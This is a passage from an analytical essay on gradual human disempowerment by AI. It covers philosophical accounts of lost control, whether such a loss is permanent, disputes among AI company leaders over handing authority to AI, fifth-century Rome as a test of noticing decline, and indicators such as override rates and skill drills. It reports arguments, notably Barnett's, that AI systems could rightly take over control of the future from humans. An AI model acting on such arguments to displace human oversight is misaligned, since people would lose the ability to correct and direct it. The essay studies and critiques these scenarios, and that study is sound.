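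But comfort might not last, which matters even to someone who cares only about welfare. An outcome worth 90 has an expected value of only 36 if there is a 60 per cent chance that comfort later turns into destitution worth 0. The verdict changes once the chance of destitution passes about 44 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether people could become too weak to protect their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to extinction. If he is right, the chance of extinction given a gradual handover must be at least 50 per cent. His figure is a personal estimate, but others share his pessimism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that humans would survive the process for long, as he writes in *The Risk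 of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

One commenter on a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post calls gradual disempowerment a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself", because people who still owned the machines might notice when conditions became terrible and change course. That hope is reasonable, but people who could still change course would not have lost control permanently.

The argument from instability is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any disputed view about the value of self-government. On this argument, control is valuable as insurance, which people would miss only when something went wrong.

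### Does control have value of its own?

Philosophers who want to give self-government a large weight need to say what exactly people would lose. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- Domination: somebody or something holds illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
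- Disenfranchisement: humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The rich people without influence are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. It is harder to say whether anyone dominates them, because power over people can be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has a lot of power over the players, but they have agreed to it and it serves their careers, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

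The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, offers the strongest case for giving control great weight. Pettit holds that people are dominated if others can interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. A servant with a kind master may eat well and go where she likes, but only because he allows it. If domination is a serious wrong, comfort without influence could wrong every human being permanently by putting them all in the servant's position.

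This argument fits a sudden takeover better than a gradual one. A servant has a master who can interfere at will, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario power is spread over thousands of firms, agencies and AI systems, and perhaps none of them could do this. Bales mostly discusses AI systems that seize power. He accepts that people would also be disempowered if the world became too complicated for them to understand and shape, but he sets that case aside, along with cases where many systems with modest goals together disempower people. In the gradual scenario, people may therefore be largely disenfranchised without clearly being dominated.

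Bales mostly avoids saying how bad any of this would be. He notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is quite different from the loss of democratic control. In a footnote, he says he thinks power can dominate people even when it happens to benefit them, if it isn't exercised for their benefit. But he adds that we must weigh this harm against the benefits. So he counts domination as a real harm, but leaves open whether it could lower the value of a comfortable future from 90 to 20.

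Anyone who proposes such a large discount also has to account for how little influence most people have had so far. A tenant farmer in Roman Gaul had no say in the direction of civilisation, and one voter among billions has hardly any. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. One reply is that small powers add up. Farmers could hide grain, flee or revolt, and their landlords knew they could. Disenfranchised people would lose these collective powers too, even if no individual noticed much difference.

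### Vigorous but marginal cultures

Kulveit and colleagues cite many of the Indigenous cultures of North America as an existing example of relative disempowerment. They describe these cultures as in some ways "more vibrant and expressive than ever". Artists combine traditional methods with new ones, people share knowledge through digital media, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures have little influence within modern states. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position, with more songs and stories than before but very little effect on a civilisation in which AI systems produce most of the culture.

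Kulveit and colleagues say that this kind of outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". This seems to conflict with their view of the economy, where they call a relative loss of influence an enormous loss of potential. They could answer that culture is only one system, and that people with a marginal culture might still control their own resources. In any case, their main worry about culture is that people would be less able to steer it and to resist harmful ideas.

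The comparison supports the word "transformation" on most of the continuity criteria, because the peoples survive, know who they are, and make art that their ancestors would partly recognise. But it starts with the present revival, after the worst had happened: epidemics, war, forced removals, and schools that punished children for speaking their own languages. The artists' success is evidence of how hard people worked to keep their cultures going, but we can learn little from it about whether the change was acceptable. Calling this history a "transformation" can describe its start and end accurately while leaving out most of what was wrong with it.

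Whyte's criterion is that a people must keep the power to direct its own changes. By that standard, a flourishing art scene can't make up for lost self-government, and relative disempowerment would be a serious loss even without violence.

The analogy is also imperfect. Comfort without influence involves no conquest or mass death, so it would be much less terrible than what happened in North America. But Indigenous peoples can still vote, bring lawsuits, and appeal to neighbours who have the same basic needs and some of the same ideas of justice. Some have regained land and legal powers this way. If AI systems ran the courts and the economy, humanity as a whole might have nobody comparable to appeal to.

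### Does the loss have to be permanent?

The abstract of the conference version by Kulveit and colleagues describes an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence that leads to an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that permanent disempowerment would be existential, but they want a separate argument for its permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three endpoints:

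- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for this.
- Permanent disempowerment: humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it, even if people are healthy and prosperous.

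To assess human influence, Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can, through suitable institutions, shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. This doesn't require supervising every machine. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations hasn't lost influence if its managers can replace the system next month. Delegation becomes an existential matter when people permanently lose the means to revise it.

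They therefore distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. A country under military occupation has very little influence today but may well be free in ten years. A comfortable society could still have a good deal of influence but no way to stop losing it. Even a long failure to recover doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, because proving that also requires explaining why recovery remains impossible.

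Making disempowerment a separate endpoint also affects estimates of risk. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that doesn't. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance that it leads to at least one of the three endpoints, the first part is 2 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe would bring the total to 7 per cent, most of which a forecaster who asked only about mass deaths would miss.

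Sienicki and Sienicki's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is smaller than it first appears, because both arguments include the premise that the loss of human influence is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect permanence, such as automated armies and competition between states, while Sienicki and Sienicki think it still needs evidence. Requiring such evidence is sensible for classifying an outcome but not for deciding when to act, because by the time anyone could prove the loss was permanent, it would be too late to prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki also concede that calling the loss existential involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they serve.

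### Disempowerment as a change of stewardship

Others think a peaceful loss of human control might not be a catastrophe. In a comment on a forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost relative power, but he says people don't generally regard this as bad, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and the rest of the population mattered too. He argues that if AI systems' interests also matter, their gain could justify humanity's relative loss.

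Kulveit and colleagues use the same aristocrats as a warning. Both uses are fair, but after the aristocrats lost power, they still had the protection of a society that needed people and extended rights to more and more of them. Disempowered humans couldn't count on that protection. The aristocrats also lost influence to farmers, factory workers and shopkeepers, who certainly had interests of their own, whereas it is still disputed whether AI systems do.

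Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he says he would be happy to give AI systems some control of the future, just as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. He thinks preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many human social and moral concepts. If either expectation is wrong, the comparison with children becomes much weaker. The transfer of control to children is also gradual and partial, since parents usually keep their own homes and savings while their children grow up, and Barnett proposes giving AI only "some control".

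His argument applies to comfort without influence and perhaps to a chosen handover, but not to destitution. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post states the condition more bluntly, accepting disempowerment as long as a "better and smarter system" takes over. This leaves open who decides what counts as better. If the new system decides, its approval is worth little, for the same reason that the contented successors' approval was.

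### Handing over control by choice

A free vote would remove one of the main objections to disempowerment, that nobody agreed to it. In November 2026 the issue became a public dispute among the leaders of AI companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

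The argument Mills describes starts from the idea that people should drive much less once the figures show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that society would want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, using rules that might derive from human values.

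Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect such a handover, though not all think it would be good.

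Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if a single ruler decided faster, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

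Castro thinks the executives may be closer in practice than they sound, and their stated positions on whether AI should govern people are similar. Amodei's reply depends on distinguishing between governing a society and completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is clear in those examples, but gradual disempowerment could erode it. A city might let AI run its traffic lights, then assign its police patrols, assess its benefit claims and draft its budget. Each of these is a task, and each decision to delegate might be sensible. After twenty years, the council would still vote on the budget, but nobody on the staff could write an alternative. Amodei says that deployment may need to slow or stop when it threatens severe job losses, or when AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision, but neither condition would clearly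 prevent the city from delegating these tasks.

A handover that people knowingly chose would be less objectionable than one that happened gradually without their noticing. But consent alone doesn't show that the result is good. One of Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", a bad future that people want, is a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion. People might vote for AI government because they had false beliefs about what it would do, or because AI-written media had persuaded them.

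A vote also can't include everyone it affects. If 8 billion people voted unanimously for an arrangement that lasted a thousand years, and 100 million people were born each year, another 100 billion people would live under it. The voters would be about 7 per cent of the total. Some people would object even if everybody voted in favour. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". On that view, people hold control in trust and have no right to give it away. John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion about individuals without appealing to God. He argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom can't justify selling oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

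Most of these objections are weaker if people can change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki would not count a handover as permanent disempowerment while people kept a realistic way to reverse it. Convergence Analysis distinguishes losing humanity's potential from keeping it and never using it well. This distinction is less helpful on Greaves's definition, because potential that people are very unlikely to use adds little to expected value. If there were only a 5 per cent chance of people ever taking back control, the expected value of the future would depend almost entirely on how well the AI systems governed.

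A right to reverse the handover would also have to work in practice. People could hold a referendum every ten years, but a vote to take back the power grid, the courts and the hospitals could be carried out only if enough people still knew how to run them. Keeping those people trained would cost money every year, and a government that valued efficiency above all else would be tempted to cut the funding.

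## Could people living through such a change tell which it was?

A right to take power back is of little use to people who haven't noticed that they are losing it. Fifth-century Rome is a useful test of whether people notice, because surviving texts record which events shocked Romans at the time. The event of 476 that textbooks now use to mark the fall of the Western Empire was not one of them.

### What the Romans noticed

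When Alaric's Goths sacked Rome in August 410, no foreign enemy had taken the city for eight centuries, and the news horrified people across the empire. Jerome, a Christian scholar living in Bethlehem, wrote that "the whole world was destroyed with the destruction of a single city", in the version printed in L'Unione Sarda's *When a civilization destroys itself*. Pagans blamed Christians for abandoning the gods who had protected Rome. Augustine, a bishop in North Africa, began *The City of God* partly to answer them, and argued that Christians should not rest their hopes on any earthly city. But the Goths left after three days, and emperors ruled in the West for another 66 years.

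The deposition of Augustulus in 476 caused so little stir that the historian Arnaldo Momigliano called it "the noiseless fall of an empire", a phrase quoted in *Decline and Fall of Rome* (2012). Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, finds no western contemporary who commented on its significance, and he thinks recent experience explains why. By his dates, the West had gone without an emperor five times between 455 and 473, once for 17 months, and each time a new emperor had eventually taken over. People could reasonably expect a sixth gap to end too. The West also still had an emperor of sorts in Julius Nepos, whom Augustulus's father had driven out of Italy in 475. Nepos lived in Dalmatia until 480, and Odoacer minted coins in his name.

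Marcellinus Comes, who wrote a chronicle in Constantinople around 518, made the earliest surviving definite statement that the western empire ended in 476. A lost eastern history may have made the same claim up to 15 years earlier, so the idea was first written down between 27 and 42 years after the event. But Marcellinus also wrote that the western realm fell with the general Aetius in 454. A later chronicler, Theophanes, thought there had been no real western emperor after 465.

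Croke argues that the idea of the Western empire ending in 476 came from Constantinople, where writers could see that barbarian kings now held the West. A senator in Rome who judged the empire by his own influence would have thought it was improving, because the senate gained power under Odoacer and his successor Theoderic. The lack of surviving Italian accounts of an ending is imperfect evidence that Italians didn't notice one, since much of what they wrote in the fifth century is lost. Croke himself thinks it would be rash to assume that none of them understood what had happened.

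The people who broke up the Western Roman Empire understood what was happening no better. ACOUP reports the historian Guy Halsall's view that these generals, emperors and allied kings were mostly committed to the empire and were competing for better positions within it, unable to imagine its end. They saw that something was going badly wrong, and some of them fought hard to fix it. But commanders who assumed the empire would always exist had little reason to give up a province or end a feud to save it.

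### Why permanence is hard to see

Observers can count the dead or check whether a council still meets, but they can't confirm at the time that a change is permanent, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards. The western Roman throne fell vacant in both 465 and 476, and for more than a year the second vacancy looked much like the first. In Greaves's secret lock-in, a few insiders know that the regime is permanent and hide it, whereas in 476 probably nobody knew that the change was permanent.

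Later events can also change the answer. Armies from Constantinople invaded Italy in 535 and captured Ravenna, the Gothic capital, in 540. Someone writing that year could have described 476 as the start of a 64-year interruption in imperial rule. But the war continued into the 550s and ruined much of the country. In 568 the Lombards invaded, and they soon took large parts of it.

How long a recovery takes depends heavily on how it is measured. The figures below for Hiroshima, the Black Death and the city of Rome come from a video script by A Happier World that is based on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

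| Loss | Measure | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Population of the city | About 10 years |
| Black Death in Europe | Population | About 200 years |
| City of Rome | Population | About 1,400 years, until the 1930s |
| Western empire | An emperor crowned in Rome | 324 years, until Charlemagne in 800 |
| Western empire | One government for all its provinces | Never |

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to estimate how human activity rose and fell over 30,000 years. They identified 154 downturns, when activity was significantly below its expected trend. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. Most people born at the start of a typical downturn would therefore have died before it ended. In about 40 per cent of cases, activity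 had returned to at least 90 per cent of its earlier level by the end of the downturn.

Populations that had more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better. Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated shocks made people better at coping with them. The causation may partly run the other way, because a population that recovers quickly has time for more downturns in a thousand years. If Riris and colleagues are right, a world that has never lost its global economy may be badly prepared to cope without it.

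Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past and possible future collapses. In a comment on the script from A Happier World, he summarised his conclusion that humanity would probably survive a collapse and recover from it, although he couldn't rule out extinction or a permanent collapse. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. A chart of population or output would show a full recovery even if they were.

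### Outside help and surviving knowledge

Many past recoveries relied on something the disaster had left intact. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and limited rail service resumed within days. The Greeks stopped writing after their Bronze Age kingdoms collapsed, and centuries later they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had come through the same crisis well. Western Europe lost most of its knowledge of Roman law, but copies of Justinian's compilation survived, and Italian scholars were teaching from it again by about 1100.

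If a change affected the whole world, there would be no unaffected society to learn from. After a sudden disaster, the knowledge that survived might still be enough to rebuild. A Happier World points out that if 99 per cent of people died, 80 million would remain, probably including some engineers, and they would still have machines and libraries. Their biggest difficulty might be getting coal, since people have already mined much of what was easy to reach.

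Gradual disempowerment could leave everyone alive but without the skills to run what they depend on. After two generations of AI-run hospitals and power grids, there might be excellent manuals but nobody who had ever done the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models dependence on AI mathematically, implies that a civilisation that had fully delegated a skill could not restore it through policy alone if the AI were lost. By the paper's own account, current evidence supports its figures for how fast skills decay, but not yet the critical thresholds that the model predicts. Some countries might also delegate more slowly than others. A country that still had human doctors and engineers could teach the rest, as the Phoenicians taught the Greeks the alphabet, but competition might force it to give them up first.

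### Signs of lost influence

Researchers can try to measure human influence while people still have some, though they can't observe whether a change is permanent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) adds the rate at which people override AI systems, and *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) suggests regular tests of how well people work without AI. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers some figures of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues don't say what levels would be dangerous and list this as an open research question, so the warnings in this table are rough suggestions.

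| Indicator | What it measures | Possible warning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of output | Income from AI systems, separate from labour and other capital | It rises while people's purchasing power falls | People may still own and direct the AI |
| Company decisions | Major decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending that nobody supervises | Managers can't explain or reverse the decisions | Managers who sign everything unread keep the count low |
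| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | Human work loses its audience | Many works have both human and AI authors |
| Companionship | Number and depth of relationships with AI | People drop human relationships for them | Lonely people may seek out AI, so it need not be the cause |
| Law and politics | Complexity of laws, AI's role in writing them, effect of votes on policy | Changing the government no longer changes policy | Laws were hard to read long before AI |
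| Overrides | How often staff reject an AI's recommendation | The rate falls but the AI's errors don't | The AI may simply have improved |
| Conversations | How often chats could distort users' beliefs, values or actions | Severe cases become common | A transcript rarely shows what the user did next |
| Unaided skill | How well people perform without AI | A sudden drop, or a slow return to form | People may not need the skill any more |

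Adoption figures are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also the hardest to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that most proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, if every programmer uses AI to write code, programmers may have become dispensable or just far more productive. The post recommends supplementing the numbers with interviews and other social research.

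Override rates seem closer to what matters, but they have a similar problem. Suppose a bank's staff check 1,000 AI recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and they catch 80. Their override rate is 8 per cent. Five years later the AI makes only 10 mistakes and they catch 8, so the rate has fallen to 0.8 per cent although they are as careful as ever. At another bank the AI still makes 100 mistakes, but bored staff catch only 8, so the override rate is also 0.8 per cent. To tell the two banks apart, somebody has to plant known errors and count how many the staff find. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays.

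The conversation measure is the only one in the table that researchers have tried on a very large scale. For *Who's in Charge?*, a team that included two researchers at Anthropic used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000. In a separate set of chats on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may only mean that different kinds of people were leaving feedback.

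Users also gave higher ratings than average to the conversations the tool flagged, and some later regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning sign. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered in its sense, because the loss doesn't stop them from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

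Official procedures can be just as misleading as satisfied users, because they can continue after power has moved elsewhere. Under Odoacer, Rome still had a senate and new consuls every year. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar scenario set around 2049, in which countries still hold elections but the winners only ratify what algorithms recommend.

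### Can people still undo it?

A more direct test is whether people could still undo the change, what that would take, and whether anyone has tried. In 560, people could have said that the loss of Roman rule in Italy was reversible, because Justinian had reversed it through nearly two decades of ruinous war. Nobody could have said this in 476, because nobody had yet tried.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegating to AI isn't disempowerment while people can still revise the delegation. If so, people need to know whether they still can, and they have a chance to test this early and with little disruption. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly practise working without AI. A tax office, for example, might process a random sample of returns by hand for a month each year and record the delay, the errors and the cost.

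A drill can reveal a problem that staff numbers don't show. Suppose the office needs 500 skilled people to run without AI, but loses a tenth of its skilled staff each year and hires no replacements. Each skilled person can train five recruits in three years.

- After 10 years, 174 remain, and one round of training restores the full staff.
- After 20 years, 61 remain, and it takes two rounds, or six years.
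- After 40 years, seven remain, and it takes three rounds, or nine years.
- After about 60 years the last one leaves, and nobody is left to teach.

Going back gets gradually harder for decades and then suddenly much harder. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* predicts a similar pattern in individuals, whose unaided performance would hold up until they had delegated a certain amount and then fall sharply. It proposes comparing people who work with AI to people who don't by testing both groups without it at intervals. A steady decline would count against the prediction.

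One office may be able to stop using AI for a month in a drill, but a whole country can't, because its suppliers, courts and banks would all have to stop together. A drill that management has approved also doesn't show what would happen if somebody powerful wanted to prevent people from stopping. If nobody ever tries to reverse an arrangement, that may be because people are happy with it or because they have given up hope.

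### Two ways to be wrong

People can mistake an ordinary change for a catastrophe, and limiting AI in response can do harm. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI will often sacrifice something valuable, and that bigger sacrifices give people stronger reasons to evade the limits. A hospital that rejects a better diagnostic system to keep its doctors in charge may lose patients it could have saved. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Some false alarms are likely if forecasters ignore the resistance predicted in *Why do we need social singularity?*, because anyone who extends a trend from a few years without resistance will miss the strike or election that reverses it.

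The opposite mistake is to recognise a real loss too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink in steps too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. For instance, an officer may still approve every strike but have only ten seconds to choose among options selected by an AI. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* suggests measuring whether AI has changed the pace of decisions and the options available, as well as whether a human approves each decision.

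The costs of the two errors can be compared. Let p be the chance that a change is a real and permanent loss, L what people would save by acting in time, and C the cost of acting needlessly. If acting works, it is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If the loss would be four times as bad as a false alarm, people should act once p is above 20 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, they should act once p is above 1 per cent. But if L includes trillions of future lives, almost any probability would justify acting, and the same reasoning would have justified resisting the printing press. For more limited losses, the decision depends on the estimate of p, which the Romans judged badly in both 410 and 476.

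Cheap precautions make the decision easier because they reduce C. Keeping a few hundred trained tax officials costs far less than banning AI from the tax office, and their drills also provide evidence about p. An institution can wait for better information while it passes its drills, but it has reason to act once it starts to fail them, even if no one can yet say whether the loss is permanent.
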